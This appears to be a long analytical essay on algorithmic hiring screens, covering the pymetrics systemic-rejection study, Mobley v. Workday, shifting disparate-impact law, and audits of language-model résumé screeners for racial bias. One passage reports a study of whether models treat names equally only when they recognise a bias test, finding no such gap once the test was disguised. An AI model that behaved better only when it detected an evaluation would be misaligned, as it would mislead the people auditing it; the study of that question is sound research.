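Some applicants will be rejected everywhere by chance. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues use the *independence baseline*, the systemic rejection rate expected if the decision for each position were independent of the others. For an applicant to positions X, Y and Z, the baseline is the chance that all three applications would be rejected if each came from a different, randomly chosen applicant.

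In the formula, $J_i$ is the set of positions that applicant $i$ applied to, and $s_j$ is the selection rate of position $j$, so $1 - s_j$ is its rejection rate. Multiplying the rejection rates gives the chance that every position rejects the applicant. The baseline is the average of this chance over all $N$ applicants who made the same number of applications:

$$P_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - s_j)$$

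The observed rate is the share of those $N$ applicants who received no recommendation at all.

On average, the tool rejected 41.8% of applications. If its decisions were independent, about 3% ($0.418^4$) of the people who made four applications would have been rejected all four times, but 10% were. The table also shows the calculation for a rejection rate of 50%, because the paper elsewhere puts the pass rate at about half.

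| Applications | People | Independent, 41.8% rejected | Independent, 50% rejected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 522 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 4% |

These figures are approximate. The study's own baseline uses the rejection rate of each position a person applied to, and it will be higher than 3% if some people apply mainly to positions that reject almost everyone. The gap at four applications may therefore be smaller than the one between 3% and 10%. But the observed rate was above the study's baseline for every number of applications, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

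The 4% figure in the paper's abstract is based on 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected ten times. With so few people, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 6%. Even 2.5% is far above the baseline, but the 522 are also a very unusual group, about one in 6,500 of the applicants in the data. The figure for four applications, which represents about 3,600 people with four rejections, is a better guide to how common the problem was.

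Applying more often helped much less than it would have if the decisions had been independent. Between four and ten applications, the systemic rejection rate fell by about 14% with each additional application. It would have fallen by 58% each time if the decisions had been independent, given a rejection rate of 41.8%.

Part of the excess could arise because people who get a job usually stop applying. Suppose people apply for one job at a time, and one in five of those the tool recommends is hired and stops looking. Then 4.4% of the people who make four applications would be rejected all four times, instead of 3.1%, even if the decisions were fully independent. The real effect is probably smaller, because most employers could hire only a few of the people the tool recommended.

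### Shared models and stored game results

One way an applicant can fail repeatedly at pymetrics is by applying to two employers that use the same model, which gives the applicant the same score each time. Forty-two models served more than one employer, linking 142 pairs of employers. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers could recognize a shared model only by its ID. But very few people applied to two employers through the same model, so these cases explain little of the excess.

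Far more often, different models scored the same game results. An applicant could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any further applications in that time. If two banks' models both give higher scores for fast play, someone who played slowly in March will probably do badly with both, even if they apply to the second bank in November.

When someone applies to two companies that use the same vendor, both companies' recommendations depend on a single session of games. Applicants may well not expect this, because they would reasonably assume that each company makes its own assessment.

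### Applying to 495 models at once

The models always give the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could also find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They used the 939 randomly chosen applicants whose results pymetrics had run through 495 models.

No applicant failed with all 495 models, so pymetrics had no general blacklist. The least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11%. But that person would have had to apply for the right jobs, because four models chosen at random would all reject them about 64% of the time.

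Nobody applies for every job a vendor handles, and an analyst in London has no use for a recommendation for a warehouse job in Ohio, so the researchers tried a more realistic version. For each person, they took the models that had actually assessed them and added every model that had at least one applicant in common with those models. This gave each person an average of 145 models, compared with the 1.23 that had actually assessed them. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many it took before the systemic rejection rate fell below 0.1%.

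It took 25 models, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. A uniform rejection rate of 50% would also give 10. The real number of applications could be higher, because several positions may use the same model and a recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a recruiter. Even this version allows for a wide range of jobs to which people might apply, because one shared applicant is enough to connect two quite different jobs.

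The simulation is good evidence that the models' decisions are correlated, but it doesn't show whether this is because the models share flaws or because they correctly identify the same weak applicants.

### The fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues used the large experiment with fictitious applications to check whether independence was a realistic standard. In that experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) applied to up to 125 jobs, each in a different county, at each of the 108 companies, and aimed to send eight applications per job. They randomly varied names and details such as age, degree and school clubs, and gave each applicant a relevant work history with employers near the job.

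The experiment did not follow individual applicants from company to company, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and listed traits, such as age group, degree and clubs, as coming from one person. Of the 318 "people" with four applications, 28.9% heard from no one, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. For the 124 with ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Other observed rates were slightly above the baseline, and a test across all the rates found no significant difference (p = 0.69). The researchers infer that the excess in the pymetrics data "may be a distinctive feature of centralized algorithmic assessment systems".

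The experiment can't support that inference, because its design made independence very likely. Kline and colleagues made the applications about equally appealing, apart from the names and other personal traits. Each fictitious person's address and work history changed with every application, and the traits that stayed the same had little effect on callbacks. Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Over ten applications, that difference would raise the share of applicants who hear from nobody from 6.39% to 6.44%, a change too small to detect in a sample of 124.

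The experiment also bypassed the kind of screening that pymetrics does. When an employer required a personality test or another assessment, Kline and colleagues filled in answers that would pass. Their data therefore wouldn't include anyone like a real applicant who kept failing the same vendor's assessment. Callbacks might have looked independent across employers even if all 108 companies had bought their assessments from one firm.

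Kline and colleagues checked whether racial gaps in callbacks depended on the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites. The gaps varied little from one such firm to another, which suggested to them that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies. But this finding concerns discrimination based on applicants' names, and doesn't show how often the same person would be rejected by every company they applied to.

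The comparison shows that the baseline formula works when applicants are interchangeable. A better test would follow real people who applied to several employers with unrelated screening methods.

### Differences in ability

Real applicants differ in ability, so any consistent measure of it would also reject some of them repeatedly. Suppose that one applicant in ten is badly prepared for the jobs, and that every employer rejects these applicants 90% of the time. Employers reject everyone else 36.4% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 41.8%. The employers have nothing in common, and their mistakes are independent. Yet about 8% of people who apply four times would get four rejections, and 3.5% of those who apply ten times would get ten. These results, calculated from invented rates, come close to the observed 10% and 4% without any shared vendor.

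Bommasani and colleagues accept the main point. They write that their lack of an outside measure of applicants' quality "affects our finding of homogenization but not our finding of adverse impact". The caveat about homogenization deserves more prominence than it gets, because the data show that rejections cluster on certain people without establishing that those people should have been accepted more often.

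The choice of baseline can change whether agreement looks excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows this for language models answering multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies had found that the models agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict. But models will also agree more often if some questions are easy and others are hard. When the baseline included each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than predicted. In hiring, the equivalent of a hard question is an applicant who would struggle to get recommended anywhere.

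They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent, so researchers have to decide in advance what the baseline may account for. If two pymetrics models both penalize slow play, for example, one could argue that they are correctly measuring something both employers care about, or that this is the kind of monoculture the study was designed to find.

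The pymetrics data alone would not settle the question, even if applicant quality were added to the baseline. In another experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. When the researchers analyzed only the forests, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the baseline counted cases as hard when the forests all got them wrong. The correlation appeared once other types of model were included. All the decisions in the Stanford study come from one vendor's models, so if those models all underrate the same person, the data will look much the same as if that person were unsuited to the jobs.

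Decisions about the same applicants from another vendor, or from recruiters who hadn't seen the scores, would help to separate the two explanations. Comparing applicants' first and second attempts at the games might also help. The data cover four years, so some people probably played again after their first results expired under the 330-day rule. If a model rejected someone's first attempt and recommended their second, the first rejection may have been partly due to a bad day, and pymetrics would have reused that day's results for every other client they applied to before the results expired. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

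### The number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), one of whom helped start the monoculture argument, make some of the strongest criticisms of it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work, because it doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same two employers, each of which screens out half of them and hires 50 of the rest. If the employers share a model, both screen out the same 500 people. If they use independent models, only 250 people are rejected by both screens. Either way, the employers hire 100 people, leaving 900 without a job.

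On this view, the important outcome is who gets the jobs. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing the first screen is worth much to someone who isn't hired, though they concede that an interview can bring practice and confidence. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the Stanford study, considers the screen much more important. As they describe her position, an applicant has a real chance only if a person will consider the application. Applicants rejected everywhere could reasonably object if a cheap alternative existed, such as employers adding some randomness to their screening.

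Hedden and Raghavan reply that even a team that misses the playoffs began the season with a chance of winning the title. They also question whether fairness calls for something like a lottery when some candidates are better qualified than others. The second reply is weaker for pymetrics than for hiring in general, because nobody has shown that the people its models recommended were better qualified.

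Separate algorithms don't help everyone equally either. People who send many applications gain much more from separate algorithms because every application brings a new assessment, according to *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023). Hedden and Raghavan point out that those people tend to be wealthier. Under a shared ranking, the candidates at the top get offers from every employer and can take the job they like best.

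It is reasonable to assume that the number of jobs stays fixed in a whole economy, but the assumption can fail in a particular market. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, model employers who see the same scores and can interview only a few people. If they all interview the top scorers, several will make offers to the same person, and all but one will be left with a vacancy. Employers could avoid this by looking further down the list, for instance by interviewing the top and third tenths of candidates and skipping the second. But they would need to know whom their competitors were interviewing, and Baek and colleagues show that an employer can't easily work this out from its own records, so the vendor would have to tell them. This crowding was probably mild at pymetrics, which recommended more than half of all applicants, though it could be worse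 among clients that interviewed only the top tier.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that a single algorithm wastes information. If it underrates a type of candidate at the start, it may keep doing so, because nobody hires such people and finds out how good they are. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a group of separate algorithms did better than one algorithm of the same quality. A single algorithm that combined all the information in the separate ones did better still, but the researchers doubt that anyone could build it. They expect competition to limit the damage, because an employer that looks for evidence its rivals ignore can hire the good candidates those rivals miss.

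Their defense fits pymetrics least well for people trying to improve their chances. They argue that a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, so the same people need not lose out every year. They dismiss an algorithm that ranks people only on traits they can't change as a "caricatured monoculture." The pymetrics models scored only game play, and an applicant's results stayed the same for 330 days. A degree earned in that time could impress a recruiter but could not change a recommendation. Letting people replay the games sooner would fix this, but it would also reward practice at the games, even if it didn't make them better at the job.

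## Mobley v. Workday and who answers for a biased tool

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to collect and sort applications, and every employer turned him down. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The lawsuit is the first to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Nearly four years later, the court has ruled on whether Mobley can sue a vendor and under which laws, but not on whether the tools are biased.

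Mobley's amended complaint alleged that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics and personality tests. By November 2026, however, the two sides were arguing about three other features, so the Stanford results are not direct evidence about the tools in dispute.

### An agent that counts as an employer

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show how the discrimination laws applied to a software vendor, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint, in which he described applying to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and being rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard had also rejected him for a job that, he said, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

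The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the same laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so a vendor can be liable if employers delegate a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this.

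The judge called Workday both an agent and an employer, since an agent counts as an employer under these laws, though press accounts differ over which term she used. Mobley never alleged that Workday would have employed him, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes, and the judge did not find that it would have. She also did not find that Workday had acted as an agent, because at that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true.

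Judge Lin gave two examples of vendors that would not be agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company has taken no part in the decision. The same is true of an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools were different because they allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared to her that nobody would be liable if the vendor couldn't be either.

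The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' unequal effects, but that is not the same as intending them. His case has rested on disparate impact ever since.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age discrimination claim. People with similar claims have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action generally includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. Anyone who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and was at least 40 at the time had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to KCCR Radio's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people joined.

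Workday had warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software in the relevant period. That figure doesn't show how many of the applicants an AI feature had scored.

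The certification was the first of two steps. After the two sides have gathered evidence, employers typically ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge then examines the collective more strictly (DWT, 2025). Workday did this on 10 November 2026. It argued that for the vast majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. If Workday succeeds, those people would have to sue individually, and few are likely to think a single rejected application is worth the cost.

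The age claims also face a legal risk that the race claims don't. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Workday could still raise it in a later appeal.

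### The 2026 rulings

Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the state-law claims because the plaintiffs hadn't connected those claims to California, but she let them try again. According to HR Dive (2026), the new complaint alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and Workday did not contest this.

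Workday argued that California law didn't cover people outside the state applying for jobs outside it. Judge Lin rejected this on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the law's reach depended on where Workday acted. Under the ruling, California law also makes a vendor liable for its own part in screening applicants, and the plaintiffs don't first have to prove that one of its customers broke the law. A California vendor could therefore face claims under state law from applicants across the country.

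The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the tools detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. But she struck a new argument that Workday was directly liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring.

She also dismissed a claim that the tools disadvantage Asian American applicants, because the plaintiff had added it without permission. The claims for Black applicants remain. Because the dismissal was procedural, the case offers no guidance on whether disparities like those the Stanford team found against Asian applicants would support a claim.

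On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed the request in November. Judge Lin will hear arguments on both the class and the age collective on 9 March 2027. To certify the class, she must also be satisfied that the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent it properly. In January 2026 she said that evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

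### What 100 rejections can prove

The plaintiffs must eventually prove that a particular practice caused a significant disparity. In 2024, Mobley only had to show that this was plausible, and Judge Lin relied heavily on his record of rejections. She compared it to more than 100 qualified applicants all failing to get a job with one employer.

His experience resembles systemic rejection in the Stanford study, and it has the same weakness as evidence. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. About 92% of applications ended without an offer. If every application had the same independent chance of success, the chance of receiving no offers from 100 applications would be about one in 2,700. But for someone who applied to jobs where only 2% of applicants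 got offers, the chance would be 13%. Mobley's record was enough to start a lawsuit, but proving a disparity will require data on other applicants.

Workday also disputes that its AI caused the rejections. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features at issue:

- *Candidate Skills Match* compares a résumé with the job posting.
- *Spotlight* measures how well an application fits the job.
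- *Fetch* suggests past applicants to recruiters.

Each customer decides whether to switch these features on. Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If those numbers are right, they seriously weaken any claim that treats a rejection through Workday as a rejection by its AI. But they don't show that the features are harmless, because rejected people will describe a rejection in much the same way whatever caused it. A useful comparison would need selection rates for each demographic group, with and without the feature.

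### Getting the data

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the records for that comparison. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday said attorney-client privilege protected the material because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. Workday could keep the privilege even while telling the public that it tests for bias. A month later, it told reporters that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups."

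Magistrate Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday had a legal right to demand it. But some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday. She encouraged the parties to work this out.

She did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports and documents prepared for the office that oversees federal contractors. EEO-1 reports count a company's existing employees by race, sex and broad job category. Workday's reports cover only its own workforce and can't show how many people a tool rejected for each job.

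A privilege that protects bias tests makes it easier for vendors to keep bad results private. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run these tests under their lawyers' direction. A vendor that follows this advice could publish a pooled audit for New York City and have its lawyers commission a separate position-level analysis. Applicants would probably see only the pooled audit. One reasonable argument for the privilege is that a company may decide not to look for problems if it expects to hand the results to opponents. But a lawyer's analysis does not make the applicant records themselves privileged, so plaintiffs can run their own tests if they can get the records from employers.

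Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, might give applicants more information about themselves. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the suit was filed in California in January 2026 and alleges that the vendor creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law. But an applicant who sees only their own score still can't calculate an impact ratio.

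### Why position-level evidence could hurt a class action

Neither side in Mobley appears to have used the Stanford study or a similar analysis so far. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This leaves open whether the expert compared racial groups job by job.

Culotta (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, writes in *New Stanford Study Reveals Bias In AI Hiring Tools* that the study strengthens every element of a disparate-impact claim and supports class-wide claims. This goes too far, because the study is about a vendor other than Workday and could make a national class harder to justify.

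A class action needs a question that the court can answer for all class members at once. In the Stanford data, about 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. If Workday's features followed the same pattern, more than two-thirds of a class of Black applicants would never have applied to such a position. Workday already argues that its features came from two companies that trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that a court could judge its role only job by job. Results that varied widely between positions would support that argument.

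The plaintiffs might do better to show a consistent gap within jobs. The four-fifths rule doesn't bind courts, so they wouldn't need every position to fail it. They could also propose smaller classes, such as everyone who applied to positions that used one feature with the same settings. In 2024 Judge Lin found it plausible that a common component caused discrimination across employers, but the plaintiffs will need evidence of such a component to get a class certified.

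The study's method is better suited to a case against a single employer, where examining one job may be enough. *Harper v. Sirius XM*, which Culotta contrasts with *Mobley*, was brought directly against the employer, but the Stanford study does not appear to have been part of the evidence there so far either.

The applicants in the study would have difficulty suing based on its results. They applied between 2018 and 2022, and a Title VII complaint must usually be filed with the EEOC within 180 or 300 days of the rejection, depending on the state. Most of their claims had probably expired by the time the study came out. The researchers were also due to delete the data by the end of 2025, so anyone seeking the records would have to get them from the vendor or its clients.

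### Whether the hiring firm carries the risk

Sarah Bana, the Stanford study's co-author, has said that the legal risk falls on the firm doing the hiring. This is correct as a warning to employers, because none of the Workday rulings reduces their liability, and Judge Lin cited the Supreme Court's view that employers can't avoid responsibility by delegating a discriminatory program to someone else. DirectEmployers, an employer association, also tells its members that vendor contracts and audits don't transfer accountability.

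Her statement leaves out vendors, which can now be sued too, at least in Judge Lin's court. The clearest route is through California law. The state's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, including when it uses software. They also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, which should help later plaintiffs with the problem Mobley has had. California regulators stress that employers remain liable as well, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

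New York City's law is closer to Bana's description, since its duties fall on the employer and not the vendor.

It is less certain whether a vendor like pymetrics would count as an agent under federal law. If a client never looked at applicants marked "do not recommend", the tool was in effect rejecting them, as the Stanford researchers assumed. If recruiters read every file and often overruled the label, the vendor would have a stronger defense. The answer could differ between clients using the same model.

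### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, arguing that he had adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). A year later, in Executive Order 14281, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported. The agency also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, which the Justice Department now considers unconstitutional. Mills still cites the EEOC's earlier view that disparate impact applies fully to algorithms, but that view no longer indicates what the agency will enforce.

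Supporters of the change argue that employers who face liability for unequal results will start hiring by race to avoid it. According to the executive order, this undermines merit and equal treatment. A gap can also have innocent causes, and an employer may need an expensive validation study to show this. These concerns apply fairly directly to screening software. Pymetrics compared racial groups' results when it chose between models. Some opponents of disparate impact might consider that choice race-conscious, even though the chosen model never used an applicant's race.

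One objection is that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a president can't repeal it by telling agencies not to enforce it. The same law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, which limits the most obvious kind of racial balancing. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss much of the discrimination that software can cause. A model may learn to favor a style of play or a gap-free work history without anyone intending it to exclude Black or disabled applicants. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed for lack of evidence of intent, and most rejected applicants would have the same difficulty.

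That last objection is the most persuasive for hiring tools. The risk that employers will balance by race is a good reason to be careful about the remedy, but ending disparate-impact liability would leave many applicants without a federal claim even if a tool rejected them for reasons unrelated to the job.

For now, private plaintiffs can still bring such claims by filing a complaint with the EEOC, obtaining its notice of their right to sue and going to court. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's applicant records during an investigation, before anyone sues. Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get comparable records through the courts. Rescinding the guidelines would also remove the clearest federal instruction to employers to check for adverse impact job by job. Employers could still face job-level evidence in court, but fewer might collect it in advance.

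### State laws and the EU

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the EEOC does. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, according to Mills. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defense to a discrimination claim. Federal law already made employers responsible for decisions they delegated, so the Connecticut provision mainly makes that explicit for software, although Mills presents it as removing an existing defense. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, so companies that hire in several states have to follow rules that are still changing.

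The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between vendors and employers in advance. It classes recruitment and applicant-screening systems as high-risk. Vendors must manage risks and examine their training data for bias, while employers must provide human oversight and tell applicants that they are using such a system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

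## Résumé screeners built on language models

The pymetrics data end in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Employers are now adopting screeners that use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to read résumés or interview applicants. Bommasani and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to résumé screening, which may be quite different from scoring games. They had no data from other vendors and knew of no workable way to get any.

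Other researchers have the same problem, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which they run the underlying language models on made-up applications. In the largest recent experiments, current models treat Black-sounding and White-sounding names almost equally. This is reassuring about one kind of bias, but the pymetrics models never used names, so a test of this kind would have missed the disparities the Stanford team found.

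### How a language model scores a résumé

One method works like a search engine. An embedding model converts the job description and each résumé into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a job description $a$ and a résumé $b$, the software then computes the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The software ranks the résumés by this number, and the recruiter looks at the highest-ranked ones.

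The other method gives a chatbot-style model the résumé, the job description and written instructions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample prompt that lists six criteria, including relevant experience, skills and seniority, and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt also includes an instruction in capitals not to judge candidates on race or other protected attributes. The model then returns a score. Scoring 1,000 résumés this way with GPT-4o cost about $10.50. The model can also give a yes or no, rank several candidates together, or write a summary for the recruiter.

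Race can influence a screener through anything in a résumé that correlates with it, such as a name, an address, a historically Black college or membership in a society for Black engineers. Deleting the name removes only the most obvious clue. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions of each résumé differed only in a closing section about community work and interests. Nine freely downloadable models identified the intended background, such as Vietnamese or First Nations, 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

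Recognizing an applicant's background didn't noticeably change the models' scores. Any overall difference between the minority and Anglo versions of the résumés was below 0.13 points out of 100. However, every résumé met all the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted everyone, so the experiment was unlikely to detect bias against borderline applicants.

An applicant's phrasing can matter too. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites research in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. An interview screener may pick up more of these clues than a résumé screener because it works from the applicant's own words. The experiments below all use written applications.

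### Swapping the names

The best-known experiment, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), found a strong preference for White names. Kyra Wilson (not the Christo Wilson who led the pymetrics audit) and Caliskan added 80 names to 554 résumés and used three embedding models to compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés and tested whether one group was overrepresented. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, and Black men's names never had the advantage over White men's names.

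The 85.1% is a share of tests and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Black men's résumés were selected, but never significantly more often than White men's, so the article's phrase "selected 0% of the time" is imprecise. Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population, so some of the preference may have been for familiar names.

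Results differ for chatbot-style models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design that Kline and colleagues had used with real employers. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models then gave a single "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should get a phone screen. The table shows six of the models. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

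| Model | Released | Answered "yes" | White rate minus Black rate | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 points (not significant) | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 points (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 points | 2.3% |
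| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 points | 5.9% |

Only GPT-3.5 favored White names. The 13 later models showed no significant gap or slightly favored Black names. Even the largest gap, for Llama 3.1 8B, gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, so all 14 models would pass the four-fifths rule.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of one model. The conclusion that recent models don't favor White names is much better supported, at least for this task. But the task was very simple. The models received the employer, job title, location and date, with no description of the work.

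Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names on each of 12 fictitious hiring profiles and asked the models for a rating out of five, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. They also tested lending and medical triage, and specified their main test before collecting any data. None of their 36 comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap between Black and White names was about 0.2 percentage points.

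Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models treat applicants equally only when they recognize a bias test. Given four identical applications with different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just reflect how similar the applications were. The researchers then disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications. Unprompted, the models called it a fairness test only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no significant racial gap. List order affected the rankings at least as much as race did, with the first candidate gaining about a tenth of a place on average.

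A badly designed test can also produce a false disparity. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, one comparison produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe adverse impact. The models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared.

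Results also depend on the decision the model makes. Keita and colleagues had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied the candidate's apparent sex and race. Every model's average estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for men than for women, while racial differences were less consistent. Résumés that signalled different races also listed different affiliations, so even the consistent racial differences couldn't be attributed to race alone.

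### Adding a real employer

More realistic prompts can make bias reappear. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

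Any gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. Colleges had a similar effect to names. Models favored candidates from the alumni networks of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory.

A gap of this size could matter legally, because Title VII also protects White candidates. If a model chose 42% of Black candidates and 30% of White candidates, for example, the impact ratio for White candidates would be 0.71.

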